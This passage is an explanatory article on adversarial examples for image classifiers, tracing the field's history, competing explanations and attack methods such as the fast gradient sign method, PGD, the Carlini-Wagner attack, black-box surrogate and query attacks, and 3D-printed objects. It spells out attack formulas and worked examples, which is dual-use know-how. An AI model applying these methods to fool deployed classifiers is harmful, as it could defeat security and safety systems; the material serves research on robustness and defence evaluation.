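$$\min_r \lVert r\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\qquad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps each of the *m* pixel values between black and white. According to Biggio and Roli, the group expected visible changes, for example to the background or the shape of the object. Instead, the changes were almost impossible to see.

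One of the networks was AlexNet, which had won a leading image-recognition contest in 2012. In a set of 64 altered photographs, the typical (root-mean-square) change to a pixel value was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than 2 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. AlexNet labelled altered photographs of a school bus and other things as an ostrich. On handwritten digits, typical changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise about 16 times as strong made the digits hard for a person to read, but 51 per cent of them still got the right label. Szegedy and colleagues also reported that many altered images fooled networks with other designs or other training data, a tendency now called transfer.

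These networks were among the most accurate of their time, and ordinary testing had not revealed the problem. The noise comparison shows how easily random tests miss it.

### When did the field begin?

Many later papers date the subject from this work. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), the slides from a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, already called it the first paper on adversarial examples. Biggio and Roli call that a misconception. They date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues disguised spam to get it past a linear filter, and Lowd and Meek followed a year later. They also point to earlier work by Matsumoto and colleagues, who fooled fingerprint readers with fake fingers, and to a 2007 workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments. Serban and colleagues also date the field to 2004, and add that papers on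 neural networks often overlooked the older literature's emphasis on threat models.

There is a strong case for dating adversarial examples early, arguably to before 2004. In 2002, Wagner and Soto published their mimicry attack on a detector that had learned normal behaviour from data.

It is harder to say what was new in 2013. Serban and colleagues credit Szegedy and colleagues with the term "adversarial example". They also write that earlier researchers had not yet adopted the idea of a minimal change, which is only partly right. Dalvi and colleagues had looked for the disguise that took the least effort, and Lowd and Meek had looked among the messages a filter accepted for the one closest to the ideal spam. But anyone reading the email could see these changes. Before 2013, nobody had shown that a highly accurate image classifier would fail on a photograph that looked the same as one it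 got right. Biggio and colleagues contributed a general attack on nonlinear models.

The two groups also had different goals for an attack. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an input that causes an error, which measures how sensitive a network is. Biggio and Roli argue that a real attacker has no reason to stop there, and would use all the change allowed to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer. Vision researchers mostly adopted the first goal. Serban and colleagues observe that earlier work had examined models used for security, such as spam filters and virus detectors, whereas the vision researchers' work applied to any use of machine learning.

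### Rare pockets

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in small "pockets" of the space of possible images. The pockets would be so rare that a random test never lands in one, but so widely scattered that one lies close to every image. The researchers compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which take up no length on the number line but lie arbitrarily close to every point on it. Other researchers blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps made worse by overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training data.

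This explains why random noise is mostly harmless, but it does not fit the rest of the evidence well. Szegedy and colleagues had fooled linear classifiers too, and these divide the space in two with a flat boundary, which cannot contain pockets. Transfer is also hard to explain, because two networks that had overfitted differently should have their pockets in different places.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tested the idea by moving an image step by step in an adversarial direction and recording the network's output. Once the answer became wrong, it stayed wrong over a wide range. They also averaged the outputs of 12 networks trained from different random starting points, to see whether the networks' individual quirks would cancel out. Attacks aimed at the whole group still caused errors on 91.1 per cent of images.

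### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite explanation, that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Take a linear model with weights *w*, and let the attacker add a change *η* to the input. The score becomes

$$w^\top(x+\eta)=w^\top x+w^\top\eta$$

Suppose no input may change by more than ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. If there are *n* inputs and the mean size of a weight is *m*, the score rises by ε*mn*. For a fixed ε, the effect on the score therefore grows with the number of inputs.

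A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, one for each of the three colours at each pixel. Let every weight have a size of 0.01, and let the attacker change each input by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the score moves by

$$150{,}528\times0.01\times\tfrac{1}{255}\approx5.9$$

Now choose the signs by tossing a coin. Most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by

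$$\sqrt{150{,}528}\times0.01\times\tfrac{1}{255}\approx0.015$$

Both changes are the same size by either the L-infinity or the L2 distance, but the attacker's has 388 times the effect of the random one. Suppose the original score is −2, and the label flips at zero. The attacker can flip it by changing about a third of the inputs by one step each. For random signs to flip it, their effect would have to be more than 130 times its typical size, which will never happen in practice. Testing with random noise measures the average case, so it would make this model look extremely stable even though an attacker can flip the label with a change too faint to see.

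Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers deliberately build deep networks, which are nonlinear, from nearly linear parts because this makes them easier to train. If the argument about linear models also applies to deep networks, a single gradient calculation should be enough to fool them. They tested this prediction with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. For handwritten digits they set ε to 0.25, which visibly changes the images but leaves the digits easy for people to read.

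| Model | Error rate under attack | Average confidence in its wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network (a neural network built from linear pieces) | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF network (scores by similarity, as in the PDF detector) | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The RBF network was also wrong more than half the time, but with almost no confidence, compared with an average of 60.6 per cent on unaltered digits. An RBF network responds strongly only near examples it has learned, while a linear model becomes more confident the further an input moves in the direction of its weights, even if the input no longer looks like anything in the training data. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to a maxout network, the network gave some digit a probability above 50 per cent for 98 per cent of the inputs, which the RBF network never did.

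The linear view also explains some of the transfer between models. Models that learn the same task from similar data should learn similar weights, so the same change would fool all of them. When the maxout network and the linear classifier both got an adversarial digit wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6 per cent of the time. The figure for the maxout and RBF networks was 54.3 per cent. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis did not explain every shared mistake.

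*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted, but objected that the original image's score is also a sum over all the inputs. If the image gets more pixels and the pattern of weights stays the same, the original score grows as fast as the attacker's effect on it, so the attacker gains nothing. High dimension alone therefore does not produce adversarial examples. The original score also has to be small compared with the effect of a change aligned with the weights, and the linear argument does not explain why training should produce models like that.

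A second objection concerns deep networks, many of which are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) introduced a way to find every region along a straight line between two images. If the linear explanation were strictly true, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. They were many regions apart, and the line crossed more boundaries in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. The result does rule out the strict version, but the looser idea that many small changes add up can still hold, because it only requires the slopes to keep roughly the same signs along the line. The success of attacks that calculate the gradient only once suggests that they often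 do.

### The geometry of high dimensions

Other researchers proposed that the cause is the large number of dimensions in the input space. The distance from an image *x* to the boundary of a linear classifier is |*wᵀx*| divided by the length of *w*. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, points out that this distance is very probably small if *w* has a random direction in a space of many dimensions, because two random directions in such a space are nearly at right angles. With *n* inputs, the distance is typically the length of *x* divided by √*n*. For the photograph above, a change of about 0.26 per cent of the image's length would reach the boundary.

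Reaching the classifier's boundary does no harm if the correct label changes at the same place. The textbook therefore compares the classifier with a second linear rule that gives the true labels. Adversarial examples exist if the image is closer to the classifier's boundary than to the true one. Adversarial examples can also exist when the image is further from the classifier's boundary than from the true one, if the two boundaries meet at a large angle, because the attacker can cross one boundary while moving along the other.

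A similar argument covers nonlinear models. Suppose that an input's 150,528 values vary independently, each following a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that a model gets 1 per cent of inputs wrong. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of all inputs then lie within a distance of 2.33 of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. A typical input is 388 from the centre of the distribution, so a change of 2.33 is small, at about 0.006 standard deviations per value if spread evenly. In such a space, any model with a noticeable average error has adversarial examples close to almost every input.

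But photographs don't form a Gaussian cloud. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, and nearly all random combinations of pixel values look like static. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues wrote that such theories often don't fully capture what happens in practice. Their experiments suggest that the training data matter as well as the dimension.

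### Useful patterns that people do not see

Ilyas and colleagues argue that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that really do help to predict the label. Suppose there are two classes, with *y* equal to +1 or −1, and let a feature *f* be any number computed from the image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The feature is useful if it goes with the label on average, so that for some positive *ρ*

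$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho$$

It is robust if it stays useful when an attacker makes the worst allowed change *δ*. For some positive *γ*,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

A useful feature that fails the second test is a non-robust feature. Ordinary training rewards usefulness alone, so a network learns both kinds.

A made-up example with two measurements shows the consequences. The first measurement averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Alone, it is right 84 per cent of the time. The second averages +0.01 and −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.003, and is right 99.96 per cent of the time. The most accurate classifier gives the second measurement 1,111 times the weight of the first and is right 99.97 per cent of the time. An attacker who can shift each measurement by 0.02 barely affects the first but can swap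 the second's class averages, which reduces the classifier's accuracy to 0.2 per cent. A classifier that used only the first measurement would still be right 84 per cent of the time under attack, but it would be less accurate than the other classifier when there was no attack. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a more general version of this problem mathematically and found that the vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the way distance is measured to tell the classes apart and the way it is measured to limit the attacker.

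To find out whether real images contain such features, they trained networks on images that looked mislabelled to people, such as a dog labelled "cat". They began with an ordinary trained network and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training image very slightly so that the network gave it a chosen wrong label, and stored it under that label. They then trained a new network only on these altered images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

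The new network did far better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing. It would have learned nothing useful if the alterations had only exploited faults in the first network. The table also includes results for larger photographs from a restricted version of ImageNet.

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
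| Altered images, wrong labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strictest test. If every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like to people will call ordinary dogs cats. A network's correct answers must therefore come from the faint patterns that the alterations added.

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features. They took a network that had been through adversarial training, which makes a model more robust by training it on attacked inputs. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same values in the network's second-to-last layer as the training image did. The new images therefore kept mainly the features that the robust network used. A new network trained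 on these images in the ordinary way was accurate and fairly robust. When they built the images with an ordinary network, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness. Both sets of images had the same number of pixels, so high dimension cannot fully explain adversarial examples.

### Replies and later evidence

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published six replies and an answer from the original team, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*. In one reply, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suggested that the small alterations in the random-label experiment might have added traces of features that people do use, and that the new network could have learned from those. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that this was possible and said it was one of their main reasons for running the version with fixed wrong labels. In that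 version, the visible features point to the wrong answer, so traces of them cannot account for the result.

Preetum Nakkiran objected that adversarial examples can be plain bugs too. He constructed some that fooled one network but did not transfer to others, and new networks could not learn anything useful from them. He also built a data set on which networks became vulnerable only when they overfitted or some labels were wrong. Engstrom and colleagues accepted both findings and said they had never meant to rule out bugs. They claimed that fixing the bugs would still leave another source of adversarial examples. Nakkiran's first finding also supports their account of transfer, because the examples that did not transfer were the ones without useful features.

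Eric Wallace suggested that the new network might simply be copying the old one through its labels. He showed that networks can learn a task from other kinds of wrongly labelled data, including images from a different collection. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this was close to their own explanation, because a network can pass on only the features it uses, and a copy would do badly on new photographs if those features were useless.

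*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that the features help networks that learn from labelled images but are of little use to networks that learn in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of an image. On this view, the features are shortcuts tied to one method of training. This narrows the claim by Ilyas and colleagues but does not overturn the result of the relabelling experiment, since most image classifiers learn from labels.

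Research on privacy has since given the idea some indirect support. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) studied attacks that use a face-recognition network to reconstruct the faces it was trained on. They found that several defences against these attacks had made networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, and that a network's robust accuracy predicted almost exactly how well the reconstruction would work. They then reversed adversarial training to make a network rely more on non-robust features. The share of reconstructions that a separate network could match to the right person fell from 84 to 6.5 per cent, while the defended network still recognised faces accurately. It had apparently learned to tell people apart by patterns that reveal little about their appearance. Torp and colleagues did not test the non-robust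 features explanation against the linear or geometric ones, and it is compatible with both. Non-robust features could determine the direction of an attack, while the large number of inputs lets a very small change in that direction have a large effect.

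## How does an attacker compute an adversarial example?

An attacker has to decide which parts of an input to change and in which direction. An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate this from the gradient. Otherwise, the attacker has to use the gradient of a similar model or estimate the target's gradient from its outputs.

### One signed step

The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues is the simplest white-box attack on a neural network. It takes a single step:

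$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The attacker keeps only the sign of each slope in the gradient and moves every input value by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. The attacker can change every pixel by ε because an L-infinity budget limits each one separately. If a pixel falls outside the valid range, the attacker clips it to that range. To get a particular wrong label, the attacker lowers the loss for that label instead.

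For example, a linear classifier with two inputs and weights (2, −1) answers "yes" when the score 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ is above zero. The input (0.3, 0.2) scores 0.4, so the answer is yes. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.15 subtracts 0.15 from the first value, whose weight is positive, and adds 0.15 to the second, whose weight is negative. The new input, (0.15, 0.35), scores 0.30 − 0.35 = −0.05, so the answer changes to no. Uniform random noise within the same budget succeeds only about 0.7 per cent of the time, because the allowed inputs form a square and the answer changes only in a triangle at one corner, which has 1/144 of the area.

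Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model, logistic regression, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, then attacked it with the signed step. With ε at 0.25, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent.

Taking the sign makes sense because the budget limits the L-infinity distance. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a variant that uses the gradient itself, so values with steeper slopes change more, which suits an L2 budget. In the example, the shortest straight line to the boundary ends at (0.14, 0.28) and has a length of 0.179, compared with 0.212 for the signed step. But it changes the first value by 0.16, which exceeds the L-infinity budget of 0.15.

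### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the long step with many short ones and recalculates the gradient after each, as the 2013 attack on PDF detectors did:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

The attacker starts from a random point within the budget and takes steps of size α. After each step, the operation Π moves the result to the nearest allowed input, which for an L-infinity budget means clipping each value to within ε of its original. Suppose a pixel's original value is 100, ε is 8 and α is 2. If the pixel starts at 105 and its slope stays positive, it moves to 107 and then to 109, which is clipped to 108. If the slope becomes negative, the pixel's value decreases.

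Mądry and colleagues, who popularised PGD, print the formula as if the gradient were always taken at the original image. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) gives the rule as above. Biggio and Roli call PGD a rediscovery of the projected-gradient attacks that security researchers had already used.

Mądry and colleagues compared the two attacks on networks that had been through adversarial training. The table gives the accuracy that remained.

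| Attack | Handwritten digits (budget 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1) | CIFAR-10 photographs (budget 8 on a scale of 0 to 255) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| One signed step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, shorter run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, longer run | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 random starts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

The longest run produced an error rate of 10.7 per cent on the digits, compared with 4.4 per cent from the single step.

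PGD can get stuck at a local maximum, where every small move lowers the loss even though another input has a higher loss. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times around each of a handful of images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that they could not rule out a few isolated points with a much higher loss.

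### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Both attacks so far fix the budget and look for the worst input within it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead fixed a wrong label *t* and looked for the smallest change that produces it, as Szegedy and colleagues had done. The requirement that the label must be *t* is either met or not, so it gives a gradient method no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a penalty:

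$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+c\,f(x+\delta),\qquad f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

Here *Z* stands for the logits, the raw class scores that the network's last step converts into probabilities. The penalty *f* is the highest score among the other classes minus the target class's score. It stops falling once the target class leads by κ, or ties for the highest score if κ is zero. A larger κ therefore gives the attacker a more confident error.

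Logits work better here than probabilities, which hardly change while a network is confident. If the correct class has a logit of 20 and the target class a logit of 0, the target's probability is about 2 in a billion. Raising the target's logit to 1 only increases that to about 6 in a billion, but it visibly cuts the correct class's lead, from 20 to 19. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives on handwritten digits. With three of the objectives based on probabilities, the attack reached a randomly chosen target label only 44 to 55 per cent of the time. With the usual training loss it always succeeded, but the changes to the images were about 25 per cent larger than with the objective above.

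The constant *c* sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too small, the search leaves the image unchanged, and if it is too large, the search reaches the target label with a larger change than necessary. Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of binary search to find the smallest value that worked. Every pixel also had to stay between 0 and 1. Clipping can leave the search stuck, because the slope is zero for a pixel that has gone well past the limit. They avoided this by writing each new pixel value as ½(tanh *w* + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searching over *w*. Finally, they rounded the result to whole brightness levels and adjusted single pixels if the rounding had undone the attack.

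The L-infinity and L0 distances needed different designs from L2. Penalising only the single largest change makes an L-infinity search swing back and forth between pixels, so the L-infinity attack penalises every change above a threshold and gradually lowers the threshold. The L0 attack runs the L2 attack, freezes the pixel that contributed least, and repeats this until the L2 attack no longer finds an adversarial example.

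The next table compares L-infinity attacks on Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs. Each cell gives the average size of the change and the success rate. On the same scale, one brightness level in an ordinary digital image is about 0.004.

| Attack | Any wrong label | Randomly chosen wrong label | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signed step | 0.004 (100%) | 0.064 (2%) | none (0%) |
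| Repeated signed steps | 0.004 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.004 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) | 0.01 (100%) |

When the attacker wanted only to cause an error, whatever the resulting label, the attack that needed the least computation worked as well as the most elaborate one. The attacks differed in effectiveness when the attacker wanted a particular label. None of them took more than a few minutes per image, so computing time would not deter an attacker.

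### The smallest change or the most confident error?

In the two-input example, the smallest L-infinity change that reaches the boundary is 0.133. It leaves the score at exactly zero, where rounding or a slight difference in the weights could restore the original answer. An attacker who spends the whole budget of 0.15 has a margin of 0.05. Biggio and Roli argue that a security test should model the second attacker, who solves

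$$\max_{x'}\Big[\max_{l\neq k}f_l(x')-f_k(x')\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,x')\le d_{\max}$$

where *k* is the correct class, *f* gives the score of each class, and *d*<sub>max</sub> is the budget.

A defender wants to know how the model performs against every change up to a stated size, and the average of the smallest changes that fool the model does not measure this. Suppose a model misclassifies half of its inputs after a change of 0.01 and the other half only after a change of 0.19. The average is 0.10, which might reassure a defender who expects changes of up to 0.05, but an attacker limited to changes of that size would still fool the model on half of the inputs.

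The vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot, had to recognise 28 kinds of object. One version of the system rejected images whose internal representation was far from anything in its training data. This defence worked against small changes to an image. With larger changes, the image's representation became indistinguishable from that of the class the attacker was aiming for, although a person would still have recognised the original object. A test that stopped at the smallest change would have missed this weakness.

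The objection applies to averaging the smallest changes, though, not to searching for them. If a tester knows the smallest successful change for every input, the robust accuracy at any ε is the share of inputs for which that change exceeds ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Biggio and Roli, builds complete security evaluation curves this way. The margin still matters when the attacker is unsure of the model's exact weights, as is normal in a black-box attack.

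### Training a surrogate

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked models on commercial services using only the labels the services returned. They trained a surrogate model, computed adversarial examples on it with the fast gradient sign method, and sent those examples to the target model.

To train the surrogate, they began with a few inputs of the right kind, in one case 100 digits that they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, and had the service label them. They trained a small network on the answers. For each input *x*, they then computed a new one,

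$$x+\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_{o}(x)\big)$$

where *F* is the surrogate's output for the label *o* that the service had given, and λ was 0.1. This picks inputs in directions where the surrogate's answer changes quickly, which is where it most needs to learn what the service would say. They had the service label the new inputs, retrained the surrogate and repeated the process. After six doublings, the 100 drawings had grown to 6,400 inputs. Random noise was no use as a starting point, because surrogates trained on it failed to learn the task.

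The first target was a digit classifier the company MetaMind had trained automatically on 50,000 images the researchers uploaded. The classifier was 94.97 per cent accurate. The surrogate built from the trackpad drawings was only 67 per cent accurate, yet 78.72 per cent of the adversarial examples made on it fooled MetaMind's model. Starting from 150 standard test images instead raised the surrogate's accuracy to 81.20 per cent and the success rate to 84.24 per cent. The same doubling would have expanded those 150 images to 9,600 inputs.

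Models hosted by Amazon and Google were even easier to fool, with success rates of 96.19 and 88.94 per cent when the surrogate was a logistic regression. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports the same rates and puts the number of queries at only 800. Papernot and colleagues also found a way to stop the doubling after a few rounds, by extending only a fixed number of randomly chosen inputs each time. They noted that large numbers of queries cost money and make an attacker easier to detect.

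These conditions favoured the attacker. The MetaMind attacks used a budget of 0.3, which leaves digits readable but visibly altered, and the researchers had created the target models on their own accounts. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) attacked Google Cloud Vision, which Google trained on a large collection of its own data. The paper distinguishes Cloud Vision from the Google service in the earlier experiments, which customers train on their own data.

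### Why attacks transfer

A surrogate can be a poor copy of the target and still be useful, because the attacker mainly needs the signs of the target's slopes. In the two-input example, a surrogate with weights (1, −3) has the wrong values for both slopes but the correct signs, so the signed step produces the same adversarial example as it does with the real weights.

When a model has many inputs, an attack can work even if many of the signs are wrong. In the earlier example of a photograph with 150,528 input values, changing each value by one brightness level moved a linear model's score by 5.9 when every sign was right. If only 60 per cent of the signs from a surrogate are right, the wrong ones cancel two-thirds of the right ones, and the score still moves by about 1.2. That is nearly 80 times the typical effect of random noise of the same size. An attacker who needs to move the score by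 2 can do so by changing each value by two levels.

Papernot and colleagues found that their surrogates' gradients correlated with those of the targets. This agreement seems to matter more than the surrogate's accuracy. In a test on traffic-sign images, examples from a surrogate with 60 per cent accuracy transferred at least as well as those from surrogates with 71 per cent accuracy. Papernot and colleagues also wrote that the surrogate's design had a limited effect, but transfer rates for nine designs ranged from 43 to 76 per cent, and the best design was a copy of the target's.

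Adversarial examples may not transfer well between two networks just because they share a design. Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with examples computed on other networks, using seven steps of PGD for each attack.

| Network used to calculate the attack | Target's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 87.3% |
| The target itself | 50.0% |
| A separately trained copy, also adversarially trained | 64.2% |
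| The same design, trained in the ordinary way | 86.0% |

Adversarial examples computed on the ordinary network lower the target's accuracy by only just over one percentage point. This fits the view that transfer depends on two models relying on the same fragile patterns, since adversarial training makes a network rely on them less.

Adversarial examples also transfer between different types of model. *Transferability in Machine Learning* reports surrogates for support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input based on the most similar training examples. A decision tree has no useful gradient because its output changes in jumps, so a surrogate can help even an attacker who knows the tree completely. Biggio and Roli add that confident adversarial examples transfer better than minimal ones, as expected if the two models' boundaries differ slightly.

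### Attacks that only query the target

If the target returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient directly, without a surrogate. In the two-input example, this takes three queries. The input (0.3, 0.2) scores 0.40. Raising the first value by 0.01 gives a score of 0.42, so its slope is 2. Raising the second value by the same amount instead gives 0.39, so its slope is −1.

For a photograph with 150,528 values, this would take 150,529 queries for one gradient and about 3 million for 20 steps of PGD. A cheaper approach is to change all the values at once in random directions. If *s* is the score, *h* a small number, and *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are directions whose entries come from a standard Gaussian distribution, then

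$$\nabla s(x)\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{s(x+hu_i)-s(x-hu_i)}{2h}\,u_i$$

Each term is a random direction, weighted by how fast the score rises along it. Their average approaches the gradient as *n* grows. With a few hundred queries the estimate is very noisy, but it can still be enough. The attack works as long as the signs of the estimate's components are right somewhat more often than chance, which is also why a poor surrogate can be enough.

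Attackers who see only the final label learn nothing from small changes near most inputs, because the label stays the same. They can start from any input that already has a wrong label and move towards the original by binary search, much as Lowd and Meek did with linear filters in 2005. In the example, (0, 1) gets the answer "no". Ten queries along the line from there to (0.3, 0.2) locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the line's length, near (0.214, 0.429). This point is 0.244 from the original, while the closest boundary point is 0.179 away.

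To get closer to the original, the attacker makes small random moves around the boundary point and records the label each one gets. Averaging the moves that led to "no", minus those that led to "yes", gives a direction that points roughly straight across the boundary. The attacker takes a step that way and searches back towards the original. In the example, one step of 0.1 reduces the distance from 0.244 to 0.208, and further rounds bring it closer to the minimum. The attack needs many queries because each answer reveals only which side of the boundary a point is on.

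### Attacks that survive a change of viewpoint

All of these methods assume that the model receives exactly the numbers the attacker calculated. A camera sees an object from a changing angle, in changing light and with some noise, and ordinary adversarial examples often stop working under such conditions. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built the changes into the calculation with a method called expectation over transformation:

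$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y_{\text{target}}\mid t(x')\big)-\lambda\,d\big(t(x'),t(x)\big)\Big]$$

*T* is a collection of possible transformations, such as rotations, changes of brightness and camera noise, and *t* is one drawn at random. The first term rewards a high probability for the target label after the transformation. The second penalises visible differences, which Athalye and colleagues measured in a colour space designed to match human perception. At each step, the attacker draws several transformations, averages the gradients and adjusts the input.

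For a solid object, *x'* is the pattern of colours on its surface, and *t* produces a picture of the object from a random viewpoint. Once the viewpoint and lighting are fixed, each pixel is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to calculate. Athalye and colleagues averaged over 40 views at a time and allowed for a 3D printer's colour errors.

In simulations with ten objects and 20 randomly chosen target labels for each, Inception v3 gave the target label in 83.4 per cent of views on average. The researchers then printed a turtle whose target was "rifle" and a baseball whose target was "espresso", and photographed each 100 times from many angles. The network had classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. It classified the altered turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16, and was correct in two. It classified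 the altered baseball as an espresso in 59, gave another wrong label in 31, and was correct in ten.

The experiment refuted the suggestion that changes of viewpoint alone would protect real systems. But the attackers had large advantages, since they had full knowledge of the network and controlled the object's entire surface. Making the attack work across a wider range of transformations also generally requires a more visible change.

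### Attack ensembles in 2026

No single attack finds the smallest change for every model, image and distance. Scionis and colleagues therefore ran seven white-box attacks on 30 networks, nearly all of them trained to resist attack, and kept the smallest change that any attack found for each image. Running all seven takes a lot of computation, so they looked for a combination that needs less. They measured computation in forward and backward passes through the network, and used 17 of the networks to decide how to divide a fixed number of passes among the attacks. At each stage, their procedure gave more passes to the attack with the largest expected improvement per pass. They then tested the resulting ensembles on the other 13 networks.

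For L-infinity, restarting attacks from new random points used 8,700 of the 12,000 passes. The L0 ensemble relied mostly on an attack built specifically for L0 distance.

New attacks are usually compared with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Over the whole range of budgets, the new ensembles did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 networks for L1 (the sum of the changes to all pixels), on 12 for L2 and on 10 for L-infinity. At the single L-infinity budget that AutoAttack normally uses, they did at least as well on only five, and were 0.2 percentage points weaker on average. Such a small difference between two very different sets of attacks is what we would expect if Mądry and colleagues' conjecture were true. There was more room to improve on AutoAttack for L2. On one network for photographs, robust accuracy was 20.3 per cent under AutoAttack and 15.5 per cent under the new ensemble.

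All seven attacks in the pool use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their results are unreliable for defences that obscure gradients or include non-differentiable steps.

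## Why did most published defences fail?

A defence can stop a gradient attack by correcting the model's mistakes, or by making the gradients useless for finding them. Researchers call the second effect gradient masking. It leaves the mistakes in place, so an attacker who finds another way to search can still exploit them. Between 2016 and 2020, a few researchers broke about thirty published defences, many of which had looked strong only because they masked gradients.

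### From software exploits to neural networks

Several of the attacks came from David Wagner's group at Berkeley. Wagner's early work was in cryptanalysis, and between 1997 and 2001 he and colleagues broke encryption used in American mobile phones, GSM phones and Wi-Fi networks. In 2002, he and Soto urged intrusion-detection researchers to adopt cryptographers' habit of attacking new designs.

Nicholas Carlini came to machine learning from software security. In *Why I attack* (2024), he says he found "easily a hundred" vulnerabilities in web applications as an undergraduate and afterwards. He and Wagner then studied defences against memory corruption, a type of bug that lets an attacker redirect a running program by overwriting part of its memory. In *ROP is Still Dangerous* (2014), they argued that many of these defences were weaker than people thought. Wagner also supervised Carlini's 2018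 thesis, *Evaluation and Design of Robust Neural Network Defenses*.

A year later, Carlini, Barresi and colleagues (2015), in *Control-Flow Bending*, examined control-flow integrity, a defence that checks each jump in a program against a list of permitted destinations. They assumed a perfect version rather than attacking another flawed one. It would allow a jump only if the program could make it when not under attack, and nobody knows how to build it. Powerful attacks were still possible in five of the six real programs they tested, because an attacker could do damage using only permitted jumps.

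They also objected to the usual score for such defences, the average share of jump destinations removed. If a defence removes 99 per cent of the destinations in a program with 10 megabytes of code, about 100,000 remain, and an attack needs only a handful. As a minimum test, they proposed applying a defence to a tiny vulnerable program. A defence that fails this test is insecure, though passing doesn't prove it secure. Both points also apply to neural networks.

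Carlini wrote in *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"* (2022) that he had prepared for the original paper by spending the first half of his PhD "getting really good at writing attack papers". He also wrote that he hadn't read the earlier research on adversarial machine learning, so he did not pick up the habit of writing attacks from the people who attacked spam filters.

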